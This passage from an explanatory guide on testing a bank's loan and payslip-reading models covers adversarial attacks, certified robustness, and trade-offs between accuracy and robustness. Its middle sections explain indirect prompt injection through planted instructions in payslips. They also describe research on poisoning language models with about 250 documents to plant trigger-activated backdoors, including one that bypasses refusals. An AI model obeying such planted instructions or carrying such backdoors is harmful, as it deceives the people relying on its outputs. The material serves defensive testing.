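- It says that the answer won't change, not that the answer is right.
- It measures a change by straight-line distance, so it doesn't cover someone who puts on a wig or turns a photograph upside down. On a loan form, clearing a €3,000 card balance is a large numerical change that costs the applicant almost nothing, and adding normal noise to an occupation makes no sense.
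- It can be wrong. In these experiments, each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of stating too large a radius.
- An attacker may still be able to force the model to abstain. The prediction procedure declines to answer when the vote is too close, and a change slightly smaller than R can push the vote near to even. On ordinary photographs, the model abstained 12% of the time with 100 noisy copies and 1% with 10,000. In a bank, forced abstentions would flood the loan officers with applications.

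It also offers no protection against tampering with the training data or the software.

### Why fixed attack suites mislead

Without a proof that a model resists manipulation, testers have to attack it, and the easiest way is to run a standard set of attacks. Several defences that passed such tests failed soon afterwards. Attack software usually follows the gradient, which shows how to change each part of the input to increase the model's error fastest. A defence can hide the gradient, for instance by rounding the inputs or adding randomness, without moving the decision boundary. The standard software then can't find the model's weak spots, even though they are still there.

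Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, whose developers all claimed they could withstand attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The researchers designed attacks that worked around this, partly defeating one defence and completely defeating the other six, whose accuracy fell to 9% or less. One of the six resized and padded each image at random. Its developers' strongest attack had left it with 32.8% accuracy, and they had dismissed as "computationally impossible" an attack that considered more of the random choices. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced the accuracy to zero.

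One of the two other defences, adversarial training, adds attacked examples with their correct labels to the training data. It kept 47% accuracy under attack on one set of small images, and the researchers found nothing to contradict its developers' claims. They didn't attack two further defences that came with proofs.

An adaptive attack is designed after a defence is complete, using knowledge of how that defence works. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with such tests, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented all 13 defences they chose. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had optimised their attack for a goal that didn't correspond to a wrong answer, so even perfect optimisation could have failed to fool the model. The successful attacks were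 simpler than the ones the developers had tried.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so their result doesn't show how often defences fail in general. It is good evidence that developers find it hard to attack their own work. They also conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy worked on all the defences. They wrote in 2020, before AI systems could read a description of a defence and write code to attack it, so a bank shouldn't count on that conclusion now.

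Athalye and colleagues list signs that an attack test is too weak:

- Allowing larger changes doesn't increase the success rate.
- Allowing unlimited changes doesn't bring it to 100%. On the loan model, an attacker who could change every field could simply copy an approved application, so a search that still fails must be faulty.
- Random guessing finds successful changes where the directed search doesn't.
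- An attacker without access to the model's workings does better than one with access.

The bank should count an application as vulnerable if any attack succeeds, rather than average the attacks' success rates. Suppose two attacks each overturn 4% of refusals, but on entirely different applications. The average is 4%, which would meet the bank's pass mark, but an attacker can choose whichever attack works, so 8% of refusals are vulnerable.

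People who didn't build the model should run the test. They should have full information about the model and start again after any change to the defences. Their report should state how long they worked and what they tried, because a week of failed attacks is weaker evidence of resistance than three months of them.

### Instructions hidden in documents

The bank's payslip reader gives attackers another way to manipulate the system. A language model receives its instructions and the applicant's document as one sequence of tokens, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. If the document contains text that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. This is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker puts the instruction in material the model reads instead of typing it to the model directly. A person looking at the payslip may notice nothing unusual.

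Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection as a threat to integrity, availability and privacy. An instruction injected through a document could make the payslip reader report an inflated income (integrity), stop it from working (availability) or make it release another customer's details (privacy). The privacy failure could happen only if the reader had access to those details.

To test for this, the bank needs pairs of payslips that are identical except that one contains a planted instruction. Without the clean copy, the bank couldn't tell a successful attack from an ordinary misreading. The instruction should be to report something harmless and easy to recognise, such as a particular wrong figure.

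Repeated attempts help the attacker. For ordinary use, the bank wanted pass^k, the probability that the reader succeeds every time. The attacker needs only one success, so the relevant measure is pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts. If an attack works 2% of the time and the attacker can submit 100 documents, this probability is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A test that tries each attack once could easily miss the vulnerability.

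The rule of three doesn't apply to attackers either, because they keep looking for an instruction that works rather than drawing at random from the bank's collection. If 299 planted instructions all fail, the bank can be 95% confident only that fewer than 1% of instructions like those would work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are requests meant to get round a model's safety rules.

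The bank should therefore limit what a successful attack can achieve. If the reader can return only a single number, has no access to other customers' records and can't approve anything, a hidden instruction can at worst produce a wrong income figure. Comparing that figure with salary payments into the applicant's account would catch most large exaggerations. The bank can test this check without guessing which instructions an attacker will think of, by replacing the reader's output with false figures and counting how many get through.

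### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning happens before the model makes its first decision. Someone might add false records to make the model worse in general, or to change its decision about a particular person. A third kind of poisoning creates a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a certain trigger. Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because none of the bank's 20,000 test cases would contain the trigger.

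Researchers used to describe the difficulty of poisoning a language model as a percentage of its training data, which suggested that larger models were harder to poison because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption.

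The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. Every size was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. The researchers trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in all.

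To measure the attack's success, the researchers compared the perplexity of the text each model generated with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable, and an increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. The attack didn't work on any size of model with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked on all of them, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

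| Model | Training text | 250 documents as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

The attack's success did not depend on the documents' share of the training data. The same 250 documents were enough for both models, although the larger one saw more than 20 times as much clean text and would have needed about 5,400 to match the smaller model's share.

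The researchers found a similar pattern when they poisoned later stages of training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect. The models still refused harmful requests without the trigger, so they would have passed a normal safety test.

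The study doesn't show that 250 web pages could compromise a commercial chatbot. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and the trend may not continue in much larger ones. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and Anthropic notes in its account of the study that earlier work found it harder to create backdoors that insert faulty code or bypass safety measures. In a separate experiment on a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The researchers didn't test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the realistic safety training that follows.

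Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data, not producing enough of them. But the defender benefits from moving second only if they inspect the data, and 250 poisoned documents among hundreds of millions are hard to find.

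The advice to test with a set number of false records instead of a percentage also applies to the bank's loan model. The figure of 250 doesn't, because the loan model is a different kind of model, trained on tables. The bank could add 10, 50 and then 250 false records to a copy of its training data, retrain the model each time, and measure how many decisions change and how many of the false records its data checks catch. It should also list everyone who can add or alter training records, including brokers, whose loans enter the data whenever the bank retrains.

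### Recovering from a successful attack

Some attacks will still succeed, so the bank also has to test how quickly it can recover. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, a draft European standard from May 2026 on the cybersecurity of high-risk systems under Article 15(5), covers recovery as well as resistance. For threats including data poisoning and altered inputs, it has separate headings for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control an attack. It also states that it does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

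The bank can time three stages of recovery, each with a target that it sets in advance.

| Stage | Clock starts | Clock stops | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | First manipulated application arrives | A person confirms the problem | 5 days |
| Containment | A person confirms the problem | The model stops deciding affected applications | 1 hour |
| Rollback | The model stops deciding affected applications | A clean version has passed its tests and taken over | 3 days |

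Suppose a dishonest broker gets six bad applications approved each day, and the bank loses an average of €1,000 on each. If detection takes 30 days and containment four hours, the bank approves about 181 bad loans and loses €181,000. Cutting containment to five minutes would prevent about one of those loans, while cutting detection to five days would prevent 150. For a slow attack like this, nearly all the benefit comes from detecting it sooner. For an agent that can send thousands of payments an hour, containment time would matter much more.

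Defaults would reveal the attack too late, so the bank has to watch for earlier signs, such as a sudden rise in one broker's approval rate, card balances that jump back a week after approval, or many applications that score just below the risk cut-off. To measure detection time, a small team can submit marked test applications without warning the staff who monitor the system, and cancel any loans before the bank pays them out. The report should include undetected attacks. If staff detect three attacks in two days each and miss a fourth, reporting only the two-day average is misleading.

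If the alarm is so sensitive that 20 odd-looking applications shut down the model, anyone can disrupt the bank by submitting 20 of them. The bank should therefore be able to stop automatic decisions for one broker or one type of application while the rest continue. It also needs enough loan officers to take over. If the model handles 300 applications a day and an officer can review 20, the bank needs 15 officers to cover a complete shutdown. It can run a drill to find out whether that many are available.

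Rollback works only if the bank has a clean version to return to. After an attack with altered inputs, the previous version may well have the same weakness, so the bank has to correct the model or tighten its checks before resuming. After poisoning, the bank can safely return only to a version trained before the false records entered the data. If they entered in March and the bank discovers them in November, every version trained since March is suspect, including those in its backups. The bank needs to log the source and arrival date of each training record, and to keep older models along with the data and code that produced them. An older version also has to pass the reliability test on recent loans before it takes over, because it may be out of date even if it was never poisoned.

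## When improving one criterion worsens another

If the bank's loan model fails the resilience test, the bank can train a replacement that is harder to manipulate. But the replacement may make more mistakes about honest applicants, or perform worse in a recession. Researchers have studied such conflicts mainly in image classifiers, and they disagree about how much of the loss is unavoidable and how much comes from poor training.

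### What attack resistance costs in accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured how adversarial training (training on attacked examples) affects accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. The attacker could change the brightness of every pixel by up to a fixed number of levels out of 255.

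| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary training: unaltered images | Ordinary training: under attack | Adversarial training: unaltered images | Adversarial training: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 92.2% | 1.0% | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4 levels | 92.2% | 0.1% | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8 levels | 92.2% | 0.0% | 79.6% | 41.9% |

Adversarial training against the largest changes raised accuracy under attack from zero to 42%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by almost 13 percentage points. Training on equal numbers of attacked and unaltered images recovered some of that loss, giving 84.7% accuracy on unaltered images, but accuracy under attack fell to 37.6%.

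Adversarial training doesn't always reduce ordinary accuracy. On handwritten digits with a weak attack, it raised accuracy under attack from 29% to 95% without lowering ordinary accuracy. When training examples are scarce, it can improve ordinary accuracy, because the attacked copies serve as extra data.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) had found a similar pattern across 18 image classifiers, in which smaller changes tended to be enough to fool the more accurate models. According to its fitted curve for one kind of attack, raising a model's accuracy from 70% to 80% roughly halves the size of the change an attacker needs. The study suggests that to distinguish similar dog breeds, a model has to respond to fine details, and an attacker can alter these without anyone noticing.

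### A task in which nobody can have both

Tsipras and colleagues also constructed a task in which the conflict is mathematically unavoidable. Each case belongs to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1, with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

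With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each weak feature has the same sign as y only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches that of y 99.9% of the time. A model trained only for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

An attacker may now move every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. If y is +1, the attacker subtracts 0.06 from each weak feature, so their mean falls from 0.03 to −0.03, the mean for the other class. The average now has the right sign only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature keeps its sign, because changing it would take a move of more than 1.

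Tsipras and colleagues proved that this limits every possible classifier, including ones that combine the two kinds of feature. Let u be a classifier's error rate on unattacked cases where the strong feature is right, and v its error rate where the strong feature is wrong, both averaged over the two classes. Its ordinary error rate is

δ = 0.95u + 0.05v

Under attack, a case with a correct strong feature and reversed weak features looks exactly like an unattacked case of the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier can't tell them apart, so it gets the attacked case right only as often as it gets the lookalike wrong, which is v. By the same reasoning, when the strong feature is wrong, the classifier gets the attacked case right with probability u. Therefore

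accuracy under attack = 0.95v + 0.05u

Multiplying the ordinary error rate by 19 gives 18.05u + 0.95v, which is at least as large as the accuracy under attack. So

accuracy under attack ≤ 19δ

If the strong feature is right with probability p instead of 95%, the multiplier is p/(1 − p).

A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without an attack. A classifier with 96% accuracy without an attack can have at most 76% under attack, and one with 99% can have at most 19%. To get above 95%, a classifier has to rely on the weak features in the 5% of cases where the strong feature is wrong. An attacker can then create the same disagreement in the other 95% of cases, where the strong feature is right. More training data wouldn't help, because the limit applies even with exact knowledge of the distributions.

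For the bank, a record of past defaults is a strong feature that applicants can't change. Applicants can change the purpose of the loan, the repayment period and the hour of the application, which are all weak features. If these weak features help predict whether honest applicants will repay, removing them will reduce accuracy somewhat, but keeping them will help dishonest applicants.

### Whether real data forces the conflict

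Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real photographs aren't like this task. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, a typical attack changes pixels by up to 0.031, while the closest two training images from different classes are 0.212 apart. After they set aside a handful of duplicate or very noisy images, the distance between classes was at least three times the size of a typical attack in all four image collections they examined.

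They then proved that a perfect classifier exists whenever different classes are at least 2r apart and the attacker can move an image by less than r. The classifier chooses the class nearest to the image. After the attack, the image is still less than r from its own class. It is more than r from every other class because it started at least 2r away, so the classifier's answer doesn't change. In the task Tsipras and colleagues constructed, by contrast, the classes overlap, and the attacker can move each weak feature the whole distance between the class averages.

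This reply shows that the theorem doesn't explain the losses on these photographs, but not how to avoid them. The proof assumes that the classifier is built with knowledge of where each class lies, including images nobody has collected yet. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) shows that a perfectly attack-resistant classifier can exist without being learnable in practice. Suppose the right answer depends on an arbitrary rule about 30 yes-or-no fields, while a 31st field, which is easy to alter, reveals the answer. A learner will find the 31st field almost at once. To learn the arbitrary rule instead, it might need to see most of the billion or so combinations of the other 30.

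The classes in these datasets are also unusually well separated, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that curated benchmarks may give a false sense of security. Classes in loan records are much less separated, since two people can submit identical forms and only one repay. No model can be right about both, so the guarantee for well-separated classes doesn't apply to the bank's data.

Experiments show that some of the accuracy lost in adversarial training comes from poor training. One adversarially trained model was right about 99% of its CIFAR-10 training images but only 84% of new ones. Under attack, the figures were 91% and 49%. This is severe overfitting. One standard remedy is dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On photographs of house numbers, adding dropout to one form of adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy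 under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. A developer who had stopped at the model without dropout might have blamed its low accuracy on an unavoidable conflict between ordinary accuracy and robustness.

### How far more data narrows the gap

More training data also reduces overfitting, and the extra data doesn't need human labels. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) describes a method in which developers train an ordinary model on the labelled data, use it to label a larger unlabelled set, and then run adversarial training on both sets. In its experiments, this lowered both ordinary error and error under attack, compared with adversarial training on the labelled data alone. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) added 500,000 unlabelled images to the 50,000 labelled ones in CIFAR-10 and found consistent gains over a leading method across a range of attack strengths.

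The bank also has unlabelled data from applicants it refused. But labelling them this way is a form of reject inference and has the same weaknesses, and adversarial training would reinforce any mistakes in the labels.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that by 2023 the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 had risen from 44% to 71% in six years. They also found that extra computing power helps adversarial training less than ordinary training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 300 million artificial images and reached 74% accuracy under attack and about 94% on unaltered images. Extrapolating from many smaller models, they predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, and that reaching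 that level would take 25,000 of the best chips of the time about 3,000 years.

Part of the remaining 10% comes from a fault in the test. When Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the images that had fooled their best model, some no longer looked like their original class. They estimate that people would also score only about 90%. The human study was small, so the exact figure is uncertain. But a model could score 100% on this test only by giving some answers that people consider wrong.

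### Where the gap stands now

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of attack-resistant models with ordinary ones, and covers 186 attack-resistant models. The third column below gives the average loss of ordinary accuracy relative to an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. The next two columns describe the most attack-resistant model in each group.

| Images and attack size | Models | Average loss | Ordinary accuracy, most resistant model | Its accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model |
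|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 98 | 7.6 points | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels | 38 | 17.5 points | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4 levels | 30 | 8.5 points | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The loss is largest on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. For most of the CIFAR-100 models, Bunzel had no ordinary model of exactly the same design for comparison. Among the ten that had an exact match, the average loss was 14 points.

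Comparing attack-resistant models with the best ordinary ones overstates the accuracy lost to attack resistance, because some of those ordinary models used far more training data or better designs. Comparing models of the same design may understate the loss on ImageNet, because Bunzel used accuracies that ordinary models reached with an older training recipe. Either way, the loss is large enough to matter to anyone choosing a model.

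The gap between attack-resistant and ordinary models has narrowed. On ImageNet, the average attack-resistant model was 25 points behind the best ordinary one in 2019 and about 14 points behind in 2024. Two of the 186 attack-resistant models each outperformed the ordinary model they were matched with by about 0.4 points. On CIFAR-10, the attack-resistant model closest to the best ordinary one was 4.3 points behind. It was a hybrid of a resistant and a non-resistant classifier.

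The newest models in Bunzel's comparison date from 2024, so it doesn't cover the latest systems. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) tested two models that answer questions about images. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate than LLaVA on unaltered images but lost less accuracy under attack. This fits the usual pattern, but it is weak evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness because the two models also differ in design and training.

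Average accuracy can also hide larger losses for some groups. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) describes studies in which adversarial training widened the differences in accuracy between classes or groups. If the bank trains its model against attacks, it should check whether accuracy falls more for seasonal workers than for other applicants.

### Resisting attacks but failing in fog

A model that withstands deliberate attacks should also withstand accidental changes within the range allowed to the attacker, since the attacker chooses the worst change available. The model may not withstand changes outside that range. Fog, for example, alters a photograph far more than an attack that can change each pixel by at most eight brightness levels, and in a different way.

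In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained a model in four ways and tested each version on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. They averaged the results for each corruption over five levels of severity.

| Training | Unaltered | Average of all 15 corruptions | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 77% | 68% | 57% | 90% | 82% |
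| With random noise | 94% | 83% | 92% | 80% | 72% | 57% |
| Against attacks | 87% | 81% | 83% | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| With varied alterations | 97% | 86% | 78% | 76% | 95% | 95% |

Training the model against attacks improved its accuracy on grainy and blurred images but lowered it from 90% to 73% on foggy images. Whether the model became more stable overall depends on how the tester averages the results. Its average accuracy rose from 77% to 81%. But when Yin and colleagues divided its error on each corruption by the ordinary model's error and averaged these ratios, it scored 8% worse than the ordinary model. This method gives a lot of weight to fog, where its error rate was 2.7 times the ordinary model's.

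Yin and colleagues explain this trade-off in terms of spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across an image. Noise changes high-frequency information, the fine detail from one pixel to the next, while fog and contrast changes mostly affect low-frequency information, the broad areas of light and dark. Training with noise or attacks makes a model rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns, so it does worse when those patterns change. To test this, they added noise of a fixed strength at chosen frequencies. When the noise was confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary model made less than half as many errors as the models trained with noise or attacks. When it was at high frequencies, the ordinary model made far more errors than the other two.

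The frequency explanation is incomplete, because when Yin and colleagues trained a model on noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%. Matching the frequencies evidently wasn't enough to prepare the model for fog. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, 2023) found that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on its data, training and design, and that developers can adjust this sensitivity to improve accuracy on altered test images.

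The last row of the table shows that stability can improve without reducing ordinary accuracy. The model in that row was trained with AutoAugment, which applies a varied mix of alterations to the training images. Accuracy improved on unaltered images and on every corruption except pixelation, where it fell from 73% to 71%. The researchers had removed changes to brightness and contrast from the mix, so the gain on contrast didn't come from training on that alteration. The table doesn't show whether this model can resist attacks.

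Accuracy can also conflict with stability even when a model isn't being trained to resist attacks. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) attributes this to shortcuts, correlations that hold in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, living near a busy factory may predict loan repayment until the factory closes. A model that ignores the postcode will be less accurate while the factory is open and more accurate afterwards. The paper recommends relying on the causes of an outcome, which should remain predictive when conditions change. A steady income is more likely to be a cause of repayment than a postcode, but a bank can rarely establish what causes people to repay from loan records alone. A causal feature can also be easy to forge, so this approach may improve stability without improving resilience.

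### Ignoring changes that matter

A model can also become too resistant to changes in its input. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied alterations that change what an image shows but not the model's answer. For example, altering a few pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, but the model still classifies it as a 3.

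The problem comes from using one distance to define a "small" change for every image. Suppose the smallest change that turns one particular 3 into a 5 has size 0.35. A developer who makes the model ignore all changes up to 0.4 forces it to misread that 5 as a 3. If the developer lowers the limit to 0.3, the model can read the 5 correctly, but an attacker might fool it with a meaningless smudge of size 0.38. No single limit avoids both errors, because a meaningful change can be numerically smaller than a meaningless one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance without this flaw is as hard as solving the original classification task perfectly.

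Researchers tested a model that was mathematically proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on handwritten digits if an attacker changed each pixel by up to 0.4 of the full brightness range. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn each into a different digit, and 40 people then labelled the images. For 88% of the images, at least 70% of these people agreed on a new digit. The model agreed with them on only 12% of the 50 images. It agreed with people on 63% of 100 digits altered by a computer program.

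The proof was correct, but it guaranteed only that the model would keep giving the original label, and for many of these images the original label was no longer right. Undefended models did better. Among digits that were altered automatically within a limit of 0.3 and that people then read differently, an undefended model matched people's labels on 33% and an adversarially trained one on none. That comparison covers only about 20 images, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same tendency when they trained a series of models against increasingly strong attacks. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

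They chose handwritten digits because these were the only images for which anyone had built models that withstand large changes. The same issue affects photographs. In Bartoldson and colleagues' test, some images no longer fitted their labels. Tsipras and colleagues had argued that attack-resistant models rely on features closer to those people use. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined 21 attack-resistant ImageNet models and concluded that this resistance doesn't guarantee that a model sorts images as people do.

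The bank could make the same mistake with income. Suppose it trains its model to give the same decision whenever income changes by up to 20%, so that inflating a payslip by that much no longer works. An applicant with a default risk of 7% then takes a 20% pay cut, which raises the risk to 11%. The model should now refuse the loan, because the risk is above the 9% cut-off, but it has been trained to approve it. Its resilience score has improved because it no longer responds to real differences in income. So besides searching for changes that wrongly alter a decision, the bank needs to list changes that should alter one, such as a large new debt, and count how often the model's decision changes in response.

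### Five measures on more than 500 models

Most of these studies compare two or three properties. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, compared five, on 234 existing models and 287 they trained themselves. The models performed three tasks from the WILDS benchmark: identifying animal species in photographs from automatic cameras, classifying land use in satellite images, and detecting tumours in tissue images. Corso and colleagues gave each model a score from 0 to 1 on each property:

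- Ordinary accuracy, on new data like the training data.
- Accuracy under distribution shift, divided by ordinary accuracy. They averaged two real shifts, such as new hospitals, and one artificial one.
- Accuracy under attack, divided by ordinary accuracy.
- Calibration, averaged over ordinary and shifted data.
- Detection of foreign inputs, such as satellite images given to the tumour model.

Most pairs of scores were only weakly related. R², the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for, was mostly below 0.2. On all three tasks, models that coped better with distribution shift also tended to be better calibrated. Ordinary accuracy was weakly negatively correlated with resistance to attack.

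The properties may still conflict despite these weak correlations. Before calculating them, Corso and colleagues sorted the models into seven groups by training method and subtracted each group's average. If adversarial training lowers accuracy and raises attack resistance for every model in its group, the subtraction removes that effect. The scores also contain a small built-in conflict. Two models that are both right 40% of the time under attack score 0.50 and 0.44 for resistance if their ordinary accuracies are 80% and 90%, so the more accurate model appears less resistant. The results do show that, among models trained in similar ways, a good score on one property is a poor guide to the others, so a tester has to measure each one.

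Some techniques improved several scores at once. The table compares the best model that used each technique with the best ordinary model, and gives the approximate gain in the average of the five scores.

| Technique | Gain in average score | Scores that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Combining several models | 0.12 | All except detection of foreign inputs |
| Varied alterations of training images | 0.08 | All except ordinary accuracy |
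| Starting from a large pre-trained model | 0.08 | Mainly distribution shift, calibration and detection |

Only adversarial training consistently produced high resistance to attack, and on the animal photographs it always lowered ordinary accuracy and performance under distribution shift. Temperature scaling, which adjusts how confident a model's probabilities are without changing its decisions, usually improved calibration without changing the other scores. Methods that train with subgroup information did not improve performance under distribution shift, although they were designed to.

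The gains probably look somewhat larger than they are, because they come from comparing the best model in each group, and some groups had more attempts. For combinations of models, each result was already the best of 50 random combinations, chosen by accuracy on separate data. The bank also shouldn't rank models by average score. A model that is easy to manipulate, scoring 0.1 on attack resistance, would still average 0.74 if it scored 0.9 on the other four properties, and would rank above a model that scored 0.7 on all five. Setting a separate pass mark for each property prevents this.

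### Catching manipulation and refusing honest applicants

Some defences leave the model unchanged and try to detect manipulated applications. They typically calculate a suspicion score and flag everything above a threshold. Corso and colleagues point out that the right threshold depends on the use, because a threshold that catches more unwanted inputs also flags more legitimate ones.

Suppose the loan model approves 10,000 applications, of which 100 are manipulated. The bank earns 1 on a good loan and loses 10 on a default. The manipulators have a default risk of 37%, like the average refused borrower, so each one who gets a loan costs the bank 3.07 on average. The honest applicants have a default risk of 1.7%, so refusing one gives up an average profit of about 0.81. The bank can refuse everyone its alarm flags, or check their income with their employer at a cost of 0.1 each. For simplicity,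 assume the check is always right.

| Alarm setting | Manipulators caught, of 100 | Honest applicants flagged, of 9,900 | Total cost if the bank refuses everyone flagged | Total cost if it checks them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 | 0 | 307 | 307 |
| Low | 50 | 20 | 170 | 161 |
| Medium | 80 | 198 | 222 | 89 |
| High | 95 | 990 | 820 | 124 |

If the bank refuses everyone flagged, the low setting is best, and the high setting costs more than twice as much as no alarm. If the bank instead runs a cheap check on flagged customers, the medium setting is best and the total cost falls by almost half. The conflict between catching manipulators and serving honest customers therefore depends partly on what the bank does after an alarm, and the bank can reduce this conflict without improving the detector.

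The result also depends on how common manipulation is. With ten manipulators instead of 100, having no alarm would cost about 31, while refusing everyone flagged at the low setting would cost about 32, because the bank would turn away 20 honest applicants to stop five manipulators. A bank that tests its alarm on a sample where half the applications are manipulated will miss this unless it recalculates the result for a realistic mix.

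False alarms may also fall mainly on unusual people. A farm worker with payslips from four employers can look like a forger. Suppose 99 of the honest applicants are seasonal workers and the medium setting flags 30 of them. Seasonal workers then make up 1% of honest applicants but 15% of the false alarms. If the bank refuses everyone flagged, it makes the system more resilient but less stable, even though the model hasn't changed. The bank should therefore rerun its stability tests with the alarm switched on.

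A defence without an alarm can have the same effect. To stop applicants from benefiting by clearing a credit card for a day, the bank considered replacing the current balance with the average over the past year. The model would then overstate the risk of someone who used an inheritance to pay off the card for good last month, because the yearly average would still include most of the old debt. The bank could let such applicants send proof of the repayment to a loan officer.

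### Telling a real trade-off from a poorly trained model

When a more resilient model is less accurate, the bank can check whether the loss of accuracy was necessary by training several candidates and comparing them on every criterion. If one candidate is better than another on all of them, the weaker candidate's faults aren't a necessary trade-off. The table below shows how four candidates might compare, with lower figures better in every column.

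| Candidate | Cost per applicant | Default rate, worst quarter | Default rate, worst stress | Refusals that manipulation overturns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary training | 0.21 | 3.1% | 5.2% | 9% |
| B: trained against manipulation, tuned carefully | 0.22 | 3.4% | 5.6% | 4% |
| C: trained against manipulation, default settings | 0.24 | 3.6% | 5.8% | 6% |
| D: without the fields applicants can easily change | 0.23 | 3.3% | 6.5% | 2% |
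| Pass mark | 0.25 | 4% | 6% | 5% |

B beats C in every column, so C was a poor model. If the bank had trained only A and C, it might have wrongly concluded that resilience costs 0.03 per applicant and still isn't good enough. None of A, B and D beats another in every column, so choosing between them means giving something up, but only B meets every pass mark.

The bank has to choose the columns before it sees the results, because with enough columns almost every model is best at something. Yin and colleagues found that training with varied alterations beat training with random noise, both on unaltered images and on average across 15 corruptions, but not on shot noise. A tester who scored each corruption separately could not have called either method better on every measure.

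Small differences between candidates may be due to chance. In a quarter with 2,000 approved loans, the standard error of a default rate near 3% is about 0.4 percentage points, so A's lead of 0.3 points over B is weak evidence that A is better. The bank can learn more from the applicants on whom the two models disagree. Suppose that over all eight quarters, each model would have approved 200 people whom the other refused. If 30 of those approved by A and 50 of those approved by B defaulted, A's default rate in this group is 10 percentage points lower. That difference is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

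Even then, the comparison shows only that nobody has yet found a candidate that beats both. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no such candidate exists for one artificial task, where the distribution is known exactly. The bank doesn't know the exact distribution of its own data, so it can only search more thoroughly. It should give each candidate the same data, computing time and tuning effort, since researchers often tune their favourite method and leave its rival on default settings. It should also train several copies of each, try methods that have improved both accuracy and resilience elsewhere, such as dropout, more data and combining models, and use fresh test cases for the final comparison. If A is still more accurate and B still more resilient, the bank has good reason to treat the conflict as real for its current data and methods, though retraining on new data could change the balance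 again.

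## Updating a model without losing the evidence for it

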